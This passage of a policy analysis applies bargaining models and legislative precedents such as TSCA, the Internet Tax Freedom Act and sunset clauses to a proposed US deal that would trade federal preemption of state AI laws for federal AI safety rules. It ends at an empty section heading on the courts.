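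| When the preemption side stops | Preemption side | Safety side |
|---|---|---|
| After receiving everything at once | 10 | −4 |
| After receiving the first quarter | 2.5 | −1 |
| After receiving the second quarter | 4 | 0.5 |
| After receiving the third quarter | 5.5 | 2 |
| After receiving the fourth quarter | 7 | 3.5 |
| Never | 6 | 6 |

In a single exchange, the preemption side can gain 4 a year by cheating, getting 10 instead of 6. If the exchange is split into four parts, it does best to keep trading until it has received the last quarter, and can then gain only 1 by cheating. Even then, the safety side comes out ahead.

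Small steps can also help two sides find out whether they can trust each other. *Starting Small and Renegotiation* (Watson, 1999) models two partners who don't know each other's intentions. They jointly set the stakes of their relationship, and each then decides whether to cooperate or betray the other. They start with low stakes and raise them over time. A companion paper, *Starting Small and Commitment*, finds that two trustworthy partners can cooperate this way however pessimistic they are about each other at first.

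Suppose the safety side thinks its partner has only a 20 percent chance of being honest. Its expected payoff from a full deal in the first year would be 0.2 × 6 − 0.8 × 4, or −2. In a trial one-tenth the size, it would lose an expected 0.2. If a dishonest partner would cheat in the trial, the safety side could then make the full deal only with an honest one, and its expected payoff in each later year would be 0.2 × 6, or 1.2.

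A clever cheat would cooperate in the trial and wait to cheat in the full deal. Suppose a dishonest partner values a gain next year at only 0.2 times the same gain today. Cheating in the trial would get it 1. Waiting would get it 0.6 now and 10 next year, which is worth 0.6 + 0.2 × 10 = 2.6 today, so it would wait. If the stakes less than doubled each year, it would do better to cheat immediately. Stakes would have to grow more slowly to make a more patient cheat reveal itself in the trial, and one that gave next year a weight above 0.4 would wait at any rate of growth.

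### Why the last step is a problem

The preemption side still gains by cheating on the last step, getting 7 instead of 6. If the safety side expects this, it won't deliver its own fourth quarter, because doing so would leave it with 3.5 instead of the 4.5 it would get if both sides stopped after three quarters.

The third quarter then becomes the last one. After receiving it, the preemption side can stop with 5.5 instead of delivering its own third quarter and ending with 4.5. The safety side expects this too, so it withholds its third quarter. The same reasoning applies to the second quarter and then the first, so the deal never starts. Game theorists call this unravelling.

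To prevent it, the preemption side needs a reason from outside the deal to complete the last step. It might want the safety side's votes on another bill, or a reputation for keeping its word. With four steps, this outside benefit has to be worth at least 1 a year. If the preemption side received everything at once, the benefit would have to be worth at least 4. Small steps therefore reduce the outside benefit needed, but they don't remove the need for one.

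In theory, 40 steps would reduce the required value to 0.1, but in Congress each step needs committee time, a place on the schedule and enough votes. If each of four bills has an 80 percent chance of passing, the chance that all four pass is only 41 percent. If Congress passed one every two years, the fourth would pass six years after the first, which is a long time in AI.

Unravelling also depends on both sides knowing which step is the last. AI policy may have no known last step, because Congress will probably need to revise any rules as the technology changes. A side that expects to want something in the next revision has a reason to finish the current step.

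### Steps that neither side can take back

Lockwood and Thomas (2002), in *Gradualism and Irreversibility*, model a game with no last step, in which two players can raise their level of cooperation but never lower it. This protects each player from losing what it has already received, but the only way to punish a cheat is to withhold future increases.

The players therefore have to increase cooperation gradually, because full cooperation at the start would leave them nothing to withhold. Each step has to leave enough for later to make the next one worth taking.

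Lockwood and Thomas work out the best path when each additional bit of cooperation has the same drawbacks and benefits as the one before, as in the running example. Let d again be the weight a side puts on next year. If d is above 0.4, the share of the deal that both sides have delivered after t steps is 1 − (0.4/d)ᵗ. If d is 0.4 or less, they deliver nothing.

| Weight on next year, d | After 1 step | After 2 steps | After 3 steps | After 4 steps |
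|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 58% | 82% | 93% | 97% |
| 0.8 | 50% | 75% | 88% | 94% |
| 0.475 | 16% | 29% | 40% | 50% |
| 0.38 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Small steps make a deal possible when neither side can take back what it has already given, but only if the sides care enough about the future. The threshold for that is 0.4, the same as in the simple repeated game. Sides that care less about the future also have to move more slowly, which is awkward if they care less because they expect to lose influence soon.

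The results are less encouraging when the first steps are worth more than later ones. Near full cooperation, another step brings almost no joint gain, but each side can still save money by skipping it. Lockwood and Thomas show that cooperation then stops short of the best level, however patient the players are. In one example, players with a d of 0.8 never get beyond 80 percent of that level. Safety rules may work like this if the first requirements catch the most obvious problems. If so, the two sides should expect to leave out the last few requirements.

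In the AI trade, unlike in this model, only the preemption half is hard to reverse. After the fourth step, the preemption side could withhold resources from all four quarters of the safety rules at once and save the full 4 a year. Small steps therefore protect the safety side only while it still has something substantial to withhold.

This affects how far apart the steps should be. If Congress passed all four steps within a few months, the safety side would have conceded everything before learning whether anyone would fund the rules. If each step came after a full budget year, the safety side could see whether the agency had received and used its money before conceding more.

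### Which parts of the AI trade divide

Bullock recommends a gradual approach for a different reason. He thinks nobody can know in advance which parts of AI the states should regulate and which the federal government should. He cites electricity, which cities regulated first, before states began to take over in 1907. In 1935, after courts struck down state rules on interstate sales, Congress gave federal regulators authority over wholesale power and left retail sales to the states.

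Under the one-to-one matching he favors, a federal bill that protected AI whistleblowers and required frontier developers to be transparent could override only state laws on those two subjects. Dean Ball's 2025 proposal matched less closely, because it would have overridden state laws on algorithmic pricing, algorithmic discrimination, disclosure and mental health. Someone who cared about discrimination would have lost state laws on it in exchange for rules that mainly benefited people worried about frontier models.

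The FRONTIER Act is already a smaller step than the June draft, and Congress could divide it further by subject.

Incident reporting would be the easiest first step. Congress could require developers to report serious incidents to a federal office and override only the matching state requirements. The office would need a small staff, and within a year the safety side could see whether the office was receiving reports and following up on them.

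Audits are harder to deliver as a separate step. An auditor checks whether a developer is following its own safety framework, so Congress would have to require frameworks first or in the same bill. The government would also have to license auditors before anyone could hire them. The safety side might have to wait two years or more to learn whether this part of the bargain was working.

Government testing of models is hard to divide into small steps. An agency needs experts, computing power and secure facilities before it can test anything dangerous, so a quarter of the budget might buy much less than a quarter of the testing. States also have few testing programs that Congress could override in exchange, so the safety side would have to offer some other concession. The power to suspend a dangerous model is even harder to divide, because a partial power would be of little use in an emergency.

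Preemption is easy to divide into steps, but its value to companies may not be spread evenly across them. A developer freed from state rules on incident reporting still has to follow state rules on everything else. If companies mainly want a single national standard, most of the benefit comes with the last step. Suppose preemption comes in four steps, with the first three worth only 1 a year each and the last worth 7. After three steps, the preemption side would have gained nothing on balance, while the safety side would be ahead by 4.5. The preemption side would then be the one worrying that the safety side might abandon the deal.

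### The case against small deals

Small deals can also use up the leverage a side needs for a large one. The safety side's main leverage is its ability to block preemption. If it agrees to the most valuable part of preemption early in exchange for something modest, it may have too little left to offer for the rest of what it wants.

Suppose the first deal overrides the state frontier laws, which companies mind most, in exchange for incident reporting. The preemption side gets 6 of its 10 and gives up 1 of its 4. In the rest of the trade it would get another 4 and give up another 3, a net gain of 1 a year. If it turned out to lose 5 from the remaining rules instead of 3, it would refuse the second deal, even though the complete trade would still have left it 4 a year better off than no deal.

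A small deal can also make further AI safety legislation less likely. Members of Congress who have voted for an AI safety bill can tell voters they acted, and may not want to spend time on another. This is a particular danger for audits, testing and emergency powers, which are harder to enact than incident reporting and probably matter more for preventing a catastrophe.

But insisting on a large deal has drawbacks too. Congress passed no trade of AI safety rules for preemption in 2025 or 2026, and a safety side that holds out may never use its leverage. A small deal would at least give a federal agency some experience, and what it learned from incident reports could strengthen the case for audits.

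The two sides can limit the loss of leverage by dividing the deal by value rather than by number of provisions. If incident reporting is worth only a tenth of the safety half, the safety side should give up about a tenth of the preemption for it. That might mean overriding state incident-reporting rules while leaving states free to require audits until Congress passes an audit requirement.

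## Sunset clauses: limiting how long a broken promise can hurt

The two sides can also limit how long a deal lasts. A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless Congress renews it. If the safety side loses 4 a year from preemption and gets nothing in return, it loses 12 if preemption lasts three years and 40 if it lasts ten.

An expiry date also changes the reversion point, which is the policy that applies if Congress does nothing. Preemption would then lapse instead of continuing. The safety side would normally need 60 votes in the Senate to repeal permanent preemption, but only 41 to block the renewal of a temporary clause. The preemption side will want that renewal, so it will have to negotiate again.

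### Which half expires

Suppose preemption expires after three years and the safety rules do not. If both sides deliver, the preemption side gains 6 a year for three years, or 18 in total. After that it loses 4 a year and gets nothing in return, so the full 18 is gone 4.5 years after preemption expires.

The table compares this arrangement with others over ten years, assuming Congress renews nothing. The last column shows how likely delivery has to be for the safety side to accept.

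| What expires | Preemption side, rules delivered | Safety side, rules delivered | Safety side, rules never delivered | Lowest p the safety side should accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60 | 60 | −40 | 0.40 |
| Preemption after 3 years | −10 | 88 | −12 | 0.12 |
| Safety rules after 3 years | 88 | −10 | −40 | None |
| Both after 3 years | 18 | 18 | −12 | 0.40 |
| Preemption after 3 years, rules after 5 | 10 | 38 | −12 | 0.24 |

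Ending both halves of the bargain on the same day cuts the safety side's worst loss from 40 to 12, but the threshold for accepting stays at p = 0.4 because the benefits shrink in the same proportion. A safety side that puts p at 0.3 should still refuse, although its expected loss from accepting would be smaller than under a permanent deal.

Staggered dates lower the threshold. If the rules outlast preemption by two years, the safety side can accept a p as low as 0.24, and the preemption side still gains 10. The preemption side could tolerate a gap of up to 4.5 years, though it would gain less with each extra year.

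A shared expiry date is worse for the safety side if the safety rules start later than preemption. Suppose preemption takes effect at once, but the agency needs 18 months to write rules and license auditors. The safety side then gives up 12 over three years and gets at most 15 in return, so it needs a p of at least 0.8. If each half instead expired three years after it took effect, the threshold would return to 0.4.

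### What the chance of renewal adds

The case for ending both halves of the deal together depends on what Congress does when they expire. Suppose it will renew the deal for another seven years if the rules have worked, and let it lapse otherwise. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that the government either delivers the rules every year or never does, and that everyone knows which by the end of year three.

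At p = 0.3, the safety side has a 30 percent chance of gaining 60 and a 70 percent chance of losing 12. Its expected gain is 9.6, compared with an expected loss of 10 from a permanent deal. The break-even value of p falls to about 0.17.

The prospect of renewal also gives the preemption side a reason to deliver the rules. If it withholds them, it gets 30 over three years and nothing afterwards. If it delivers them, it gets 18, plus another 42 if Congress renews. It should therefore deliver if the chance of renewal would then be more than about 29 percent.

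An expiry date also lets the safety side withdraw its half of the deal after a breach, but only when that date arrives. Suppose the deal comes up for renewal every T years and d is again the weight a side puts on next year. Keeping the deal is worth 6/(1 − d) to the preemption side. Breaking it at the start of a term is worth 10(1 − dᵀ)/(1 − d), so the deal holds only if dᵀ is at least 0.4.

| Years between renewals | Lowest d at which the deal holds |
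|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.74 |
| 5 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 0.91 |

With ordinary turnover in Congress, d was about 0.86, which is high enough for a three- or five-year term but not a ten-year one. If both factions are losing influence quickly and d is 0.475, only a one-year term works. Congress could hardly renegotiate AI policy every year, and no company would plan around a national standard that might expire in twelve months.

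### When today's law is tomorrow's default

Jacob Gersen, a legal scholar, argues in *Temporary Legislation* (2007) that Congress should favor temporary laws when it responds to a newly recognized risk. Lawmakers know little about such a risk at first, and an end date makes them return to it when they know more. Frontier AI fits that description. But renewals give lobbyists repeated chances to influence the law, as Rebecca Kysar argued in 2006 about temporary tax breaks. AI companies can afford a renewal fight every three years more easily than safety groups can.

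David Baron's *A Dynamic Theory of Collective Goods Programs* (1996) models a legislature that sets the size of a program each session. If no proposal wins a majority, last session's program continues by default, so members consider how each vote will limit their later choices. Over time, the program moves toward the size the median legislator wants. If AI policy works this way, a permanent deal will not preserve the original compromise for long unless the median legislator likes it.

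One side may also reject a policy that suits both today because the other could refuse to drop it when circumstances change. Wioletta Dziuda and Antoine Loeper study this problem in *Dynamic Collective Choice with Endogenous Status Quo* (2016), where players' preferences change with circumstances and each agreement stays in force until the players reach another. Even players with quite similar preferences can behave like bitter opponents. Dziuda and Loeper find that an automatic sunset, which returns policy to a fixed default each time, makes the players better off under fairly mild conditions.

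Some members of the safety side might accept three years without new state laws while a federal agency gets started, but they would vote no if they expected to need 60 senators to restore the states' powers.

Letting policies last can also have advantages. In *Mandatory versus Discretionary Spending* (2014), Renee Bowen, Ying Chen and Hülya Eraslan compare public spending that continues until the parties agree to change it (mandatory) with spending that falls to zero without a new agreement (discretionary). A party that agrees to a mandatory program knows the program will continue even if that party loses power. In their model, mandatory programs lead to more spending on things that benefit both parties. Both parties expect to do better with mandatory programs if they are patient, power changes hands often and their preferences are not too far apart.

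The safety rules resemble the public good in this model, and an expiry date would remove the protection that a lasting default gives them. Preemption is closer to the policy that Dziuda and Loeper's players are afraid to try. Together, the two papers suggest that preemption should expire and the rules should continue. That would suit the safety side very well, but the preemption side would lose on the deal after seven and a half years. Staggered expiry dates are a compromise between that arrangement and one the preemption side could accept.

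### Two temporary preemptions that became permanent

In 1996 Congress amended the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which regulates the files that credit bureaus keep on consumers. The amendments stopped states from regulating certain subjects, including how companies share customer information with their affiliates. The preemption was due to lapse on January 1, 2004, after which states could have passed stricter laws.

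Lenders and credit bureaus wanted to keep a national standard, and the strict financial privacy law that California enacted in August 2003 was a recent example of the state rules they could face without one. That December, President Bush signed a law that made the preemption permanent. The law also gave consumers a free credit report every year and new protections against identity theft.

Consumer groups therefore got something valuable out of the deadline, but they could use it only once. After Congress made the preemption permanent, the industry faced no further deadline at which it would need the groups' cooperation.

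The Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998 is closer to the AI proposal in duration. For three years, it barred states from imposing new taxes on internet access or discriminatory taxes on online sales. States that already taxed access could continue.

Congress extended the ban repeatedly. It lapsed for about five weeks in 2001 and for 13 months from November 2003, after which Congress renewed it retroactively. Congress made the ban permanent in February 2016, and the states that had kept their old taxes had to end them by mid-2020.

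Some senators had tried to pair renewal of the ban on taxing internet access with a bill to let states collect sales tax from more online sellers, but Congress made the ban permanent without that bill. Few members wanted voters to blame them for a tax on internet access, so a threat to let the ban lapse was hard to believe. As a result, the deadline gave the ban's opponents little leverage.

### Expiry dates on other laws

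The federal ban on certain semi-automatic weapons shows what could happen to safety rules with an end date. Its supporters accepted a ten-year limit to get it through Congress in 1994. In March 2004 the Senate voted 52 to 47 to add a ten-year renewal to a bill protecting gun makers from lawsuits. Supporters of the gun makers' bill then turned against the whole package, and it failed 90 to 8. The ban expired that September without its opponents having to win a vote on repeal.

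The expiry date on the 2001 tax cuts helped the side that had opposed parts of the law. Republicans passed the cuts through budget reconciliation. Senate rules for such bills limited how much they could increase deficits beyond the budget's ten-year window, so Republicans set the cuts to expire after 2010. In December 2010, President Obama agreed to extend all of them for two years in return for longer unemployment benefits and a temporary payroll tax cut.

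Obama had just won reelection when the tax cuts next came up for renewal. If Congress did nothing, taxes would rise on nearly everyone, including the high earners Republicans most wanted to protect. Obama did not want taxes to rise on middle incomes, but letting all the cuts expire was more acceptable to him than to Republicans. In January 2013 Congress made most of the cuts permanent but let the top rate return to 39.6 percent.

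A deadline can also give power to someone outside the original bargain. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 shields companies from some lawsuits when they share information about cyber threats. Its protections expired at the end of September 2025, and Congress has since renewed them only in short-term spending bills, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026) reports two lapses so far. The latest extension ends on December 11, 2026.

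The law has support from both parties, and a House committee voted unanimously to renew it through 2035. *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that banks and utilities want the same. But Rand Paul, the Republican who chairs the responsible Senate committee, has blocked a long renewal. He wants Congress to add a provision that was not in the 2015 law, against government pressure on social media companies.

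The damage has been modest so far. Michael Daniel, who leads an association of companies that share threat information, told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change", but he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organizations from starting to share. AI safety rules could suffer more from short extensions, because an agency would struggle to hire experts for jobs that might end in ten weeks.

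### The three-year limit in the Great American AI Act

The June 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act would have ended its preemption three years after enactment. In *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (2026), Andy Jung of TechFreedom, a technology policy group, counted this as a concession to opponents of preemption. The concession did not win many of them over. A commission of House Democrats responded that the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue".

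It is less clear how long the safety half would have lasted. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* gives an end date for preemption but none for the safety duties. DLA Piper reported that the transparency and audit requirements would also expire after three years.

The safety side could accept a p as low as 0.12 over ten years if only preemption expired, but it would need at least 0.4 if both halves of the bargain expired without renewal, and more if the audits started late. The draft also authorized CAISI's $100 million a year only for 2027 through 2029. Congress often funds programs after their authorizations run out, but CAISI's supporters would have had to defend its budget just as the preemption came up for renewal.

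If Congress had passed the draft at the end of 2026, preemption would have ended in late 2029, after Trump's term, under a president and a Congress elected in November 2028. Neither side could know who would win those elections. The new majority might renew preemption and drop the safety rules, or keep the safety rules and let preemption lapse. Supporters of preemption might also try again to pass it through reconciliation, as they did with the moratorium in 2025.

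State laws would probably take effect again when the preemption ended, because preemption makes a state law unenforceable but does not remove it from the state's code. In *Tua v. Carriere* (1886), the Supreme Court held that Louisiana's insolvency law, which a federal bankruptcy act had suspended, came back into force when Congress repealed the act. California would not have to pass SB 53 again unless it had repealed the law in the meantime. It might have to rebuild any staff and reporting systems it had cut.

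It is less clear whether states could have prepared new laws during the three years. According to The Daily Signal's *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*, the draft would have forbidden states to "establish, continue in effect, or enforce" laws specifically regulating AI development. That wording would not have stopped legislators from holding hearings or drafting bills.

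A state might also try to pass a development law that takes effect only when preemption ends. Such conditional laws have some precedent. Fu and Phillips-Robins note that Connecticut and Maine passed labeling rules for genetically modified food that would start only if enough other states did the same. But an AI company could argue that passing the law already counts as "establishing" it. Congress could settle the question by allowing states to enact laws that start on the expiry date.

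This would strengthen the safety side's position at renewal. Companies might not mind much if preemption lapsed and only the state laws from 2025 and 2026 returned. They would probably offer more for a renewal if several large states had stricter laws ready to take effect.

The FRONTIER Act's narrower preemption has no end date. In the running example, the safety side loses 12 over three years of broad preemption. If it loses 2 a year under the narrower clause, its losses reach 12 after six years and keep growing. The safety side would do better with the broad clause in the long run, but only if that clause really expired.

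### Would preemption really expire?

Bullock worried that the June draft might "indefinitely" lock in a framework designed for 2026. With a three-year limit, this would happen only if Congress renewed the preemption. The credit reporting and internet tax cases show that Congress might renew it.

Let v be the chance that Congress renews preemption for seven more years even though nobody delivered the safety rules. The safety side's loss from a breach is then 12 + 28v.

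| Chance of renewal after a breach, v | Safety side's expected loss from a breach | Lowest p it should accept |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 0.17 |
| 0.25 | 19 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 26 | 0.30 |
| 0.75 | 33 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 40 | 0.40 |

Even if renewal is certain, the safety side is no worse off than under permanent preemption. The danger is that it will accept a deal because of the end date when it would otherwise refuse. At p = 0.25, it expects to gain 6 if preemption will lapse after a breach, but to lose 15 if Congress is sure to renew.

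Two cases are too few to estimate v reliably, and both preemptions had wide support. AI preemption has been much less popular, and parents' groups and state officials would probably help fight a renewal. The bigger risk may be that Congress puts a short extension in a spending bill, as it did with the internet tax ban and the cybersecurity law. Safety advocates in Congress would have to risk a government shutdown to stop it, and they might face the same choice again a few months later.

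Still, an expiry date is probably the best leverage the safety side could get within the preemption clause itself. The threat to let preemption lapse is most credible when the other side has broken the deal completely, because a safety side that has received nothing is better off by 4 a year without preemption.

The threat not to renew is much weaker against partial delivery. Suppose the government has enforced the rules halfheartedly, so that they are worth 5 a year instead of 10. The safety side would lose 1 a year if both halves lapsed, so it has some reason to renew on those terms. If the preemption side understood this, it could deliver rules worth just over 4 and expect to keep its preemption. To get more, the safety side would have to convince the preemption side that it would give up a slightly useful deal to hold out for a better one.

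## Escrowed provisions: nothing takes effect until the other side delivers

A sunset clause limits what the safety side can lose after a breach, but preemption still begins when the bill becomes law. Congress could instead enact both halves of the bargain but delay preemption until the safety rules are in force. Preemption would then be an escrowed provision, like the buyer's money in a house sale, which a third party holds until the seller hands over the deed.

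The preemption side would not have to win a second vote, as it would if Congress passed the safety rules now and promised preemption later. State laws would stay in force until federal rules replaced them, so the safety side would not have to rely on a promise.

### How escrow changes what each side wants

Suppose each side gains 10 a year from its own provision and loses 4 from the other side's. In an ordinary bill, preemption is certain but the safety rules are in force only with probability p, so the safety side expects 10p − 4 a year and the preemption side expects 10 − 4p. If preemption applies only while the safety rules do, both are in force with probability p and otherwise neither is. Each side then expects 10p − 4p, or 6p.

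At p = 0.3, the safety side would lose 1 a year from an ordinary deal and should refuse it. With escrow, each side would gain 1.8. The safety side can accept at any p above zero, because a complete failure to deliver leaves it where it started.

Escrow also removes the preemption side's incentive to delay the rules. In an ordinary deal, that side saves 4 for every year the rules are late. Under escrow, it loses 6 for each year of delay, which is its net gain from the full trade. An AI company that would otherwise welcome an underfunded testing agency therefore has a reason to lobby for the agency's budget. If that lobbying raised p from 0.3 to 0.6, each side's gain would double to 3.6.

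The preemption side would still prefer an ordinary deal if it could get one. At p = 0.5, an ordinary deal gives it 8 and the safety side 1, while escrow gives each side 3. The combined gain is smaller under escrow, 6 instead of 9, because companies get no relief from state laws when the federal rules don't arrive. So the preemption side should accept escrow only if it believes the safety side would otherwise refuse, which is easiest to believe when p is below 0.4.

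### Triggers, reversal clauses and hammers

If the trigger, the condition that starts preemption, operates only once, it protects the safety side only until preemption starts. Suppose preemption starts when an agency issues its rules and then continues whatever happens. The preemption side then gains by cutting the agency's funding, and the safety side's expected payoff is again 10p − 4, where p is now the chance that the agency keeps enforcing its rules.

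A reversal clause deals with this by restoring state law if funding or enforcement stops. The 2025 moratorium had no such clause, and Hung (2026), in *State Autonomy in AI Governance*, criticized it for giving states no procedure to reclaim their authority.

A reversal clause can help even if only some breaches trigger it. An earlier estimate gave the rules a 95 percent chance of avoiding repeal, a 60 percent chance of adequate funding, and a 60 percent chance of serious enforcement if funded. The table shows what each side would expect per year under those odds.

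| What brings state laws back | Safety side | Preemption side |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.6 | 8.6 |
| Repeal or loss of funding | 1.1 | 4.3 |
| Repeal, loss of funding or weak enforcement | 2.1 | 2.1 |

Weak enforcement is hard to prove, but anyone can see a funding cut in the budget. A clause that covered only repeal and funding would be enough to make the deal worth accepting for the safety side. The preemption side would also get much more from it than from a clause that covered everything, so the two sides might settle on the narrower clause.

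A hammer is a default rule that takes effect if an agency misses a deadline. Congress could provide, for example, that if the Commerce Department has not issued incident-reporting rules within a year, the reporting terms of California's SB 53 apply nationwide. A hammer can replace a missing regulation, but the government still has to hire people to enforce the default rule.

An inseverability clause voids the whole bargain if a court strikes down one part. This protects against a ruling that removes the safety rules but leaves preemption in place.

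### The chemicals law of 2016

Congress escrowed preemption in 2016, when it rewrote the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA), the main federal law on industrial chemicals. Michal Freedhoff, who helped negotiate the deal, says in Holland & Knight's *Delays in EPA's Chemical Risk Analyses Invite State Regulations* (2026) that avoiding a patchwork of state laws was one of the main reasons manufacturers supported more federal oversight.

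Preemption under the law works one chemical at a time. According to the U.S. Code's *Title 15*, it does not begin until the federal action on that chemical takes effect. The sequence is as follows:

1. Until the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) takes up a chemical, states may restrict it.
2. EPA names the chemical a high priority and then publishes the scope of its review. From that point, states may not adopt new restrictions on the uses and hazards under review, though they can keep enforcing old ones. Lawyers call this "pause preemption".
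3. The pause ends when EPA publishes its evaluation or when its deadline passes, whichever comes first. EPA has three years, plus a possible extension of six months.
4. If EPA finds an unreasonable risk, states may act again while it writes a rule. Once the rule takes effect, it displaces state restrictions on the same uses and hazards.
5. If EPA finds no unreasonable risk, that finding displaces state restrictions too.

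Without the deadline in the third step, an agency friendly to industry could open a review, never finish it, and so give companies preemption for nothing. Bloomberg Law's *Practitioner Insights* points out that states also get up to six months of warning between the high-priority designation and the start of the pause, and that any restriction they adopt in that window stays in force until EPA's final action.

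The negotiators added many exemptions. States kept the restrictions they had imposed before April 22, 2016. They also kept the power to act under any state law in effect on August 31, 2003, and EPA's *Frequent Questions on the Frank R. Lautenberg Chemical Safety* interprets this to include regulations that states have yet to write. California's Proposition 65, a 1986 law that requires warnings about toxic chemicals, qualifies. The first ten chemicals EPA reviewed were exempt from the pause. States may also copy a federal requirement and enforce it themselves, as long as their penalties are no stricter than the federal ones.

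A state can apply for a waiver from the pause, which EPA must grant if the state's concern rests on peer-reviewed science and certain other conditions are met. If EPA does not answer within 110 days, the state gets its waiver automatically. This is a small hammer provision in the states' favor, because EPA cannot defeat an application by ignoring it.

### What ten years of escrow produced

EPA has fallen far behind. Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026) reports that a court-approved settlement required the agency to finish eleven evaluations in 2026, and that it had finished one by the end of June. EPA completed its evaluation of 1-bromopropane, a solvent, in August 2020. The law gave it two years to issue a final rule, but it still had not issued one almost six years after the evaluation.

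Courts can also undo what the agency delivers. On September 15, 2026, a federal appeals court threw out EPA's 2024 rule on methylene chloride, along with the risk finding behind it. The court found the agency's risk assessment arbitrary and unsupported by substantial evidence (Bergeson 2026, *The East Fork Decision*). Because preemption here depends on a federal rule, states should now be free to restrict methylene chloride again. An ordinary preemption clause would have kept blocking state restrictions even after the court threw out the federal rule.

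The escrow therefore protected the states much as its designers intended. In May 2026, Bloomberg Law's *Delays in EPA's Chemical Risk Analyses Invite State Regulations* reported that a missed deadline had left states free to regulate more than a dozen chemicals. But escrow did not get the federal rules written on time, even though industry was supposed to want them. This is the case where p is low, so 6p is small, and neither side has lost or gained much.

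Freedhoff blames poor execution of the law, especially its funding, and does not think preemption itself failed. The 2016 deal let EPA charge companies fees, but only up to 25 percent of the program's costs or $25 million a year, whichever is lower (Environmental Law Institute, *TSCA Legislative Action in 2026*, 2026). Even that authority was about to expire this September when Congress extended it to December 11 (Bergeson, *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA's TSCA Fee Authority*, 2026).

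Another likely reason is that preemption was not worth enough to companies. Bloomberg Law found that few states had written comparable rules for the chemicals that EPA's delay left open. If preemption is worth 3 a year to a manufacturer and the federal rule costs it 4, the manufacturer is better off if neither takes effect. Escrow makes the preemption side want delivery only if state laws cost it more than federal rules would. That may be changing for chemicals. *Proposed TSCA Amendments*, a law firm's comparison of two reform drafts, describes state restrictions as expanding.

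AI companies may be in a similar position. The frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois are much alike and fairly light, so escaping them is probably worth less to them than avoiding mandatory federal audits. Companies fear the laws that states might pass in 2027 and later. The escrow would motivate companies only as long as that threat seemed real, so the safety side has a reason to keep state legislatures active while it waits.

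### Hammers for hazardous waste

In 1984 Congress wanted companies to stop burying untreated hazardous waste, but it did not trust EPA to write the rules. The agency's head had resigned the year before amid a scandal over its hazardous waste cleanup program. So Congress set deadlines of 24 to 66 months for EPA to decide which wastes companies could safely dispose of on land. If EPA missed a deadline, the law would in most cases ban land disposal of that waste altogether, as the Environmental Law Reporter (1984) explained.

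A total ban was worse for industry than almost any rule EPA might write, so companies that would normally have welcomed delay needed the agency to finish. EPA announced that it had completed the restrictions on May 8, 1990, the last deadline, according to EPA's *Resource Conservation and Recovery Act*, an archive of its press releases.

The same law gave EPA six months to set standards for any waste it later added to the hazardous list, but imposed no automatic ban if the agency missed that deadline. EPA missed it, and the Environmental Defense Fund sued, according to EPA's *Historical Information about the Hazardous Waste Land Disposal Restrictions (LDR) Program*. The agency then agreed to a schedule and issued the remaining standards in stages between 1991 and 1998. The comparison suggests that the threat of an automatic ban helped EPA meet deadlines, but the six-month deadline also gave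 the agency much less time.

Congress left the agency little room for weak rules, either. *The 1984 RCRA Amendments*, a law review article, observes that many provisions were nearly indistinguishable from the regulations they required EPA to write, and that many took effect without any regulation. Writing such provisions required Congress to know a lot about waste treatment. It knows less about frontier AI, and a detailed default rule written in 2026 could be a poor fit by 2028.

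An agency's own draft can also serve as the default rule. When Congress overrode many state food-labeling laws in 1990, it specified that the Food and Drug Administration's proposed rules would become final if the agency missed a two-year deadline. Fu and Phillips-Robins note that state leaders had feared weak federal rules and distant enforcement. Congress responded with tough rules that states could enforce but not change.

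For AI, the closest equivalent to the 1984 hammer would be a total ban on releasing new models. The ban would get companies' attention, but few people would believe Congress would let it take effect. A default that applied an existing state law nationwide would be milder and much easier to believe.

### A threat to the states: insurance agents in 1999

Preemption can itself be the penalty for not delivering. In the 1990s, an insurance agent who worked across the country needed a separate license from every state, each with its own requirements. The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999 gave the states three years to fix this. Unless a majority of them adopted uniform licensing laws or agreed to accept one another's licenses, a new national body would license agents and override conflicting state rules.

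The threat worked by the standard the law set. In September 2002 the state insurance commissioners' association certified that 35 states had qualified, more than the 29 jurisdictions required, so the national body was not created. But the law counted large and small states equally, and California and Florida were still outside the arrangement years later. In 2015 Congress voted to create the body anyway.

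A similar threat could give AI companies some of the uniformity they want. Congress could pass a law that preempts state incident-reporting laws only if states refuse to accept a common form. States would have a reason to coordinate, and companies could file one report. The safety side would keep its state laws but get no federal rules, so this would work better as a small first step than as the full trade.

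### Border triggers in the 2013 immigration bill

After the disappointment of the 1986 immigration law, the senators who wrote the 2013 bill put part of legalization in escrow. Unauthorized immigrants could apply for a provisional status soon after the government submitted plans for border security and fencing. They could not get green cards, which confer permanent residence, until at least ten years had passed and the government had carried out several measures. These included 700 miles of fencing, 38,405 Border Patrol agents on the southern border, a system for tracking departures at airports and seaports, and mandatory electronic checks of workers' immigration status.

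These conditions measured effort, but Senator John Cornyn of Texas wanted to measure results. He proposed that nobody get a green card until the Border Patrol was stopping 90 percent of illegal crossers. The Senate set his amendment aside by 54 to 43. Both sides had reasonable fears. Supporters of legalization feared that a hostile administration could keep the rate at 89 percent forever, and their opponents feared that the government could hire every agent on the list and still not control the border.

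The drafters also guarded against sabotage by lawsuit. If litigation had prevented the government from completing a measure after ten years, immigrants could apply for green cards anyway, so opponents of legalization would have gained little by suing to delay the fence.

The House never voted on the bill, so nobody knows whether the triggers would have worked. They did not persuade many House Republicans. Provisional status would have come before most of the enforcement, and a trigger that depends on the president's own officials does little to reassure people who distrust the president. In February 2014, Speaker John Boehner said there was widespread doubt that the Obama administration could be trusted to enforce the law.

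### What the courts allow

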